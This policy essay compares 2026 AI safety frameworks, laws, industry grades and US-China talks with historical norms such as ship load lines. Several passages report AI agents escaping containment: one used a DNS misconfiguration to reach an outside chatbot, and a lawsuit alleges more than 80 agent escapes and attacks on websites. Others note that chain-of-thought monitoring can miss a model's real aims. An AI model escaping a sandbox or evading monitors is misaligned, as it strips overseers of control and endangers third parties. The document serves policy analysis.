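International standards bodies have so far written little about dangerous capabilities. In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers matters such as who is responsible for an AI system and how the organisation reviews its risks, but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach.

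The European standards committees may eventually matter more. Under the AI Act, a company can rely on the code until a harmonised European standard exists. That standard would replace a text drafted for one occasion with one that a permanent body revises. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of a G7 agreement in Hiroshima. Readers can use its entries, such as those in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, to compare how companies describe their testing, but the companies write the answers themselves.

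A shared format helps companies as well as readers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework explaining how it complies with both California's SB 53 and the European code. It kept its Preparedness Framework separate because that document includes practices the law does not require. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework, so a promise that OpenAI makes only in the voluntary document may be harder to enforce.

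### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

OpenAI changed its rules again after a second escape, described in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 20 September, an AI agent in training was working on a search task when it exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours.

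In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Unless staff had wrongly cleared this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that goal an "aspirational north star" because models change in unexpected ways as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

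OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release. During research, the company relies on isolating models because it doesn't yet trust their training to make them behave. It trains them without internet access behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out.

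OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the output also stops if the control system fails. This would not have helped much in September, when the delay came before anyone gave the order. The system now also pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, which is more useful for that problem.

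Much of the monitoring depends on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's finding about Astra makes this a serious weakness in any safety case that relies on monitoring.

### Which norms are costly

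Most of these norms combine a coordination standard with a costly rule, as car-safety regulations do. Developers gain from sharing test methods and report formats because customers and regulators can then compare results. OpenAI, for example, is working with other companies on a common scale for rating the tricks that get round a model's safeguards. Acting on the results, however, costs developers money.

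| Norm | Kind of rule | Who owns the text | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Costly to follow, cheap to publish | Each company, with a legal minimum | State attorneys general, European Commission | Fines |
| Tests before release | Coordination on methods, costly to run | Each company; the EU code | European Commission; elsewhere mostly the company | Fines in the EU |
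| Outside evaluators | Costly | Company and evaluator, by agreement; the EU code | European Commission; elsewhere mostly nobody | Fines in the EU |
| Model reports | Mostly coordination | Each company, with a legal minimum | State attorneys general, European Commission | Fines |
| Safety cases | Costly | Each company | The company | None |
| Halting training | Costly | Each company | Its executives and board | None, unless the promise is in a framework that the law covers |

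The law is therefore weakest for the norm that costs developers the most to follow. CSIS makes a similar point about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, consistent with its Seoul promise, but no authority could have forced the company to restrict access.

OpenAI seems to accept that a company will find it hard to bear this burden alone. In September 2026 it said it wanted compulsory national rules and would work on common standards with other developers whether or not governments helped. In late November it proposed shared limits on how capable new models may become, with developers having to prove their safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more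 capable AI*, 2026). It wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where to set the threshold or what would count as passing. A leading company also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals, much as British shipowners wanted foreign ships to carry load lines.

### How well the companies comply

The broadest independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

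| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The three Chinese companies had published no safety framework. This is a clearer failure for Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments, which included publishing one. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Some of the published frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The index recommended that OpenAI end its executives' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

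The grades call for some caution because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Three of the four companies that did not answer the survey failed, so some low grades may partly reflect missing answers. But other assessors have reached similar results. According to CSIS, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B- and other leading developers a C or worse. CSIS also reports that SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates risk management, gave no company more than 34 per cent.

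All three assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, so they are better at detecting missing policies than violations of existing ones. The evidence for the 2026 index also ends on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, have since written independent reports on that incident, which come closer to checking what a company actually did.

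On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of these incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports a further accusation that the company obstructed state investigations. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

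The reported legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. If the state wins on that point, companies' voluntary safety promises could become enforceable in California as statements to the public, even where no AI law requires them. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or make fewer.

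## Whether those AI norms would survive a change of leader

California can sue OpenAI because the company is based there and wants to keep doing business there. The threat of a lawsuit would matter less if the leading developer were in Hangzhou, or if most people ran models that no company controlled. The lead could pass to another American company, to Chinese companies, or to governments that took over AI development. Users could also switch from the leaders' models to open-weight ones. Some of these shifts are much further along than others.

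### From one American company to another

The leader in AI has already changed several times. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another. The norms survived, but the three companies had similar policies, so these changes are weak evidence of whether the norms would survive under a leader with poorer policies.

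xAI and Meta would be a harder test, since the Future of Life Institute gave them an F and a D+. If either took the lead, American state laws and the EU's AI Act would still oblige it to have a safety framework and assess its risks. Whether it ever halted a training run would depend on its own executives.

A common standards body could keep the rules going when one member fell behind. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies are considering a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led body to test frontier models. However, no law yet requires xAI to join such a body, whereas American law requires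 most brokers to join theirs.

### From American to Chinese companies

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as hacking (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main evidence is a model from Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier.

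The chairmen of both committees are Republicans who want the US to build its own open-weight models, and the comparison with Mythos came from a competitor of Z.ai. NIST, the US standards agency, is a more neutral source, and its finding was narrower. It found that Z.ai's model was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model.

Even by the committees' account, Chinese companies are still behind American ones, though they are catching up. The committees say that much of this progress comes from using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce those models' abilities. If so, taking the lead would be harder than closing the gap, because there would be nobody ahead to copy. The United States has also been limiting the chips that China can buy, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that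 the US tightened those limits just before the two presidents met in November.

China's aims as leader are harder to judge. Chinese companies' 2024 commitments resemble the Seoul ones but leave out the promise to withhold a dangerous model. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). So the possible successor publicly asked for more control than the incumbent did, unlike in the load line and nuclear export cases. China's government could also enforce such a rule on its own companies.

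But the same government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and a ban on releasing dangerous weights would hinder that. It may also distrust rules that come from Washington. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes American scrutiny of Chinese models to "a deep worry of losing its sci-tech hegemony".

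### From company-run models to open-weight ones

Of the four shifts, this one is the second furthest along, after the one between American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, though neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

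A market-access condition works by threatening to block a sale, so it has no hold over a developer who gives its model away. A government can still penalise the companies that use the model, as a port inspector can detain a foreign ship. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the committees' proposals, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work. That rule would depend on where a model was made, so an equally dangerous American model would still be allowed.

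A port inspector can also see a ship's load line, but the committees warn that an AI model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", none of which has to disclose the model's origin.

Several safety norms stop working once a model's weights are public. A company can filter requests and watch for misuse only while the model runs on its own servers, and the committees estimate that removing a model's built-in safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The norms that still matter are those on whether to release the weights at all, and the Chinese commitments are weakest on that question.

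The committees compare Chinese AI models with the telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but a company that runs 25 model families is not tied to any one supplier. Finding the copies of these models may be harder than replacing them.

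Chinese developers may also share their models less freely. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would have some of the effect of a safety rule, though for other reasons.

### From companies to governments

No government has taken over a leading AI developer, and the US government shows little sign of wanting to. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intends to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and that he regards the Justice Department as the main guardrail. China is closer to a takeover, since state funds and state-owned shareholders support its leading developers, but those developers are still companies.

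Governments can enforce rules much better than companies, but they often exempt themselves. The load-line convention does not apply to warships, and inspectors in India see only the nuclear facilities that India calls civilian. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national-security uses. The first norms governments dropped would probably be publishing reports and using outside evaluators, because both conflict with secrecy.

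The ability to stop a model might be more likely to survive, since armed forces have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in November that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

### When federal policy turned in 2025

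The United States has already partly tested what happens when a sponsor of AI norms loses interest. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order that made American dominance in AI the priority. In June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

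The duty to report ended at once, but much else continued. The renamed centre kept testing companies' models by agreement and now has more partners than the old institute had. California and New York passed their laws after the change of leader, and used the computing threshold from the order that Trump had revoked. As with nuclear safeguards, others adopted a rule while its first sponsor was losing control of it, although here the sponsor had given it up deliberately.

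The companies' most demanding promises held up less well, and the main examples below date from after January 2025. The timing alone does not prove that federal policy was the cause. The companies mostly blame their rivals, though a federal law binding all of them would have removed that excuse.

### The clauses about rivals

OpenAI added one in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It must first do four things, which OpenAI lists in its announcement:

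- confirm that the risks have really changed
- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The third condition gets easier to meet as more dangerous models come out, because each new one adds less to the total risk. The fourth sets a minimum that falls whenever the rival weakens its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics immediately objected to the clause, and that the same revision made testing for mass disinformation voluntary. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, stated in its title.

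OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause. Z.ai's September release looks like the kind of event it was written for, but OpenAI has announced no adjustment and tightened its controls that autumn. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the whole framework, so the clause may not last in its present form.

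Anthropic relaxed its safety policy without waiting for a rival to act. Its first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with separate lists of what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

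What remains of the promise to delay depends on the competition. It covers models that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every close competitor can make such a case | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
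| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead | Nothing specific |

The first promise therefore ends if Anthropic loses its lead, and the table's last row describes a bad change of leader. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table leaves out.

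The company had made smaller changes before. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the dangers in question did not depend on such people. The company had reasons for both changes, as British ministers did for moving the load line in 1906.

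thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's critique, accuses the company of "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thinks it better to say so openly than to break them quietly. An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor defended the change, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Disclosure and outside access have moved the other way. Anthropic's new policy requires regular reports on its models' risks, reviewed by outsiders whom an independent trust has the power to approve. OpenAI is letting four research groups, including METR, examine its models and monitoring on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

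So the companies have loosened the promise that would burden them most and added to the less burdensome ones, much as state legislators did when they cut down their bills.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of this kind in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the summit that followed, the two governments agreed to keep exchanging views and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they made no binding agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In Shenzhen in November, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not publish any.

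The incident channel is a coordination standard, because each side wants the other to answer. A limit on how capable models may become would require each side to give something up, and neither government has publicly proposed one to the other. Britain also accepted the easier rule first with radio. It accepted the duty to answer distress calls in 1903 and full exchange between ships in 1912. That sequence is encouraging, but Britain gave up nothing by answering distress calls, and the case shows only that agreement on an easy rule can be followed by agreement on a harder one.

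### Fear of accidents and fear of rivals

Those who expect the norms to last rely mostly on shared fear. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company's leaders argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's conduct gives this some weight, since it tightened its rules after each of its two escapes in 2026. Disasters also helped spread the load line and nuclear safeguards.

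The people who expect the norms to fail often work at the companies that set them. Anthropic's argument about the weakest developers is the best short statement of their case, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI's statement that its own pause hurt it competitively. The disagreement is about timing. If a frightening accident or a common rule comes while the cautious companies still lead, the norms may bind whoever leads next. OpenAI has written of a "closing window to establish durable safeguards", which concedes that the companies' influence may not last.

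### The norms against the historical cases

The load line, nuclear exports and the Marconi dispute are the closest comparisons, because in each a leading power or company tried to make others bear a cost. All but one of the AI norms resemble some stage of those stories:

| Norm | Closest case | Prospects if the lead goes abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods and report formats | SOS | Good, unless China's standards bodies write a rival set |
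| Safety framework | The load line of 1876, which each owner placed himself | Fair as a document, poor as a limit |
| Tests before release | The load-line tables of 1882, in voluntary use | Fair, since developers want to know what their models can do |
| Outside evaluators | Classification societies, which shipowners choose and pay | Poor outside Europe |
| Safety cases | None | Poor, since only their authors require them so far |
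| Halting training | The gold standard on enrichment | Poor without a common rule |

California's SB 53 works much like the Merchant Shipping Act of 1876. Under both, a company sets its own limit and the state can punish it for exceeding that limit. Parliament could set load lines itself in 1890 only because Lloyd's Register had produced tables that worked for most ships. Nobody has such tables for AI models. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests, but has not said what score should count as dangerous.

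The load line also shows which penalties matter. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and spends $5 billion running its models. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent, monitoring those models would cost another $1 billion. The largest European fine would be $300 million, and a Californian fine would be $1 million. If fines were the only threat, the developer would save money by ending the monitoring unless it prevented about $700 million a year in losses from accidents and lawsuits.

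The European Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market, as Britain's Board of Trade could detain a ship. A developer that made a fifth of its $10 billion in sales in Europe would risk losing $2 billion. The same threat would constrain a leading Chinese developer for as long as it wanted European customers. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and sells little in Europe.

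Nuclear exports suggest that countries are more likely to keep a rule they helped to write. Russia kept full-scope safeguards after it overtook the United States partly because the Soviet Union had helped to found the suppliers' group. Only one Chinese company signed at Seoul, and current plans would not improve on this much. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for international standards, but one of its headings is "The United States should lead". A body that one country dominates may keep its members only while they trust that country, as the GOST council in Minsk found with Ukraine.

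The United States also has leverage over Chinese developers, similar to what it had over the Emirates' Korean reactors, because they want American chips. But it uses its export controls to slow the developers down and does not offer them chips in return for accepting safety tests.

Marconi lost because only Marconi gained from its rule. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see the leading companies' safety proposals similarly, as partly a way to shut out smaller rivals. The comparison is unfair to a safety test that also protects the public, but it becomes fairer if the test costs a small company far more than the danger of its models justifies. Governments with their own AI companies would then have the same reason to resist the test that Germany had to resist Marconi's rule in 1903.

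### What is different about AI

An international load-line convention came 54 years after Britain's first permanent load-line law, and nuclear suppliers took 14 years to adopt the American condition. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. Z.ai's release came five months after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, which is less time than most governments need to pass a law. Rules that name particular tests will go out of date quickly, so a body that can revise them matters more for AI than it did for ships.

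Few companies train frontier models, which ought to help the norms survive a change of leader. Seven governments began the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and about as many companies could settle the rules for frontier training if they wanted to. They could also monitor one another fairly easily, since training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing. Far more people can run a finished model, so rules on its use would probably be harder to maintain.

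The seller of a reactor can cut off its fuel, as the United States did to India, but a downloaded model needs nothing more from its maker. An owner can unload an overloaded ship, but nobody can recall published weights, so a rule adopted after a model's release comes too late for that model.

Copying does make one norm, outside testing, easier to keep. A company can refuse to let outsiders test a model on its own servers, but anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight one. NIST could therefore measure the capabilities of Z.ai's model without the company's cooperation, which no government can count on being able to do with the American developers' closed models.
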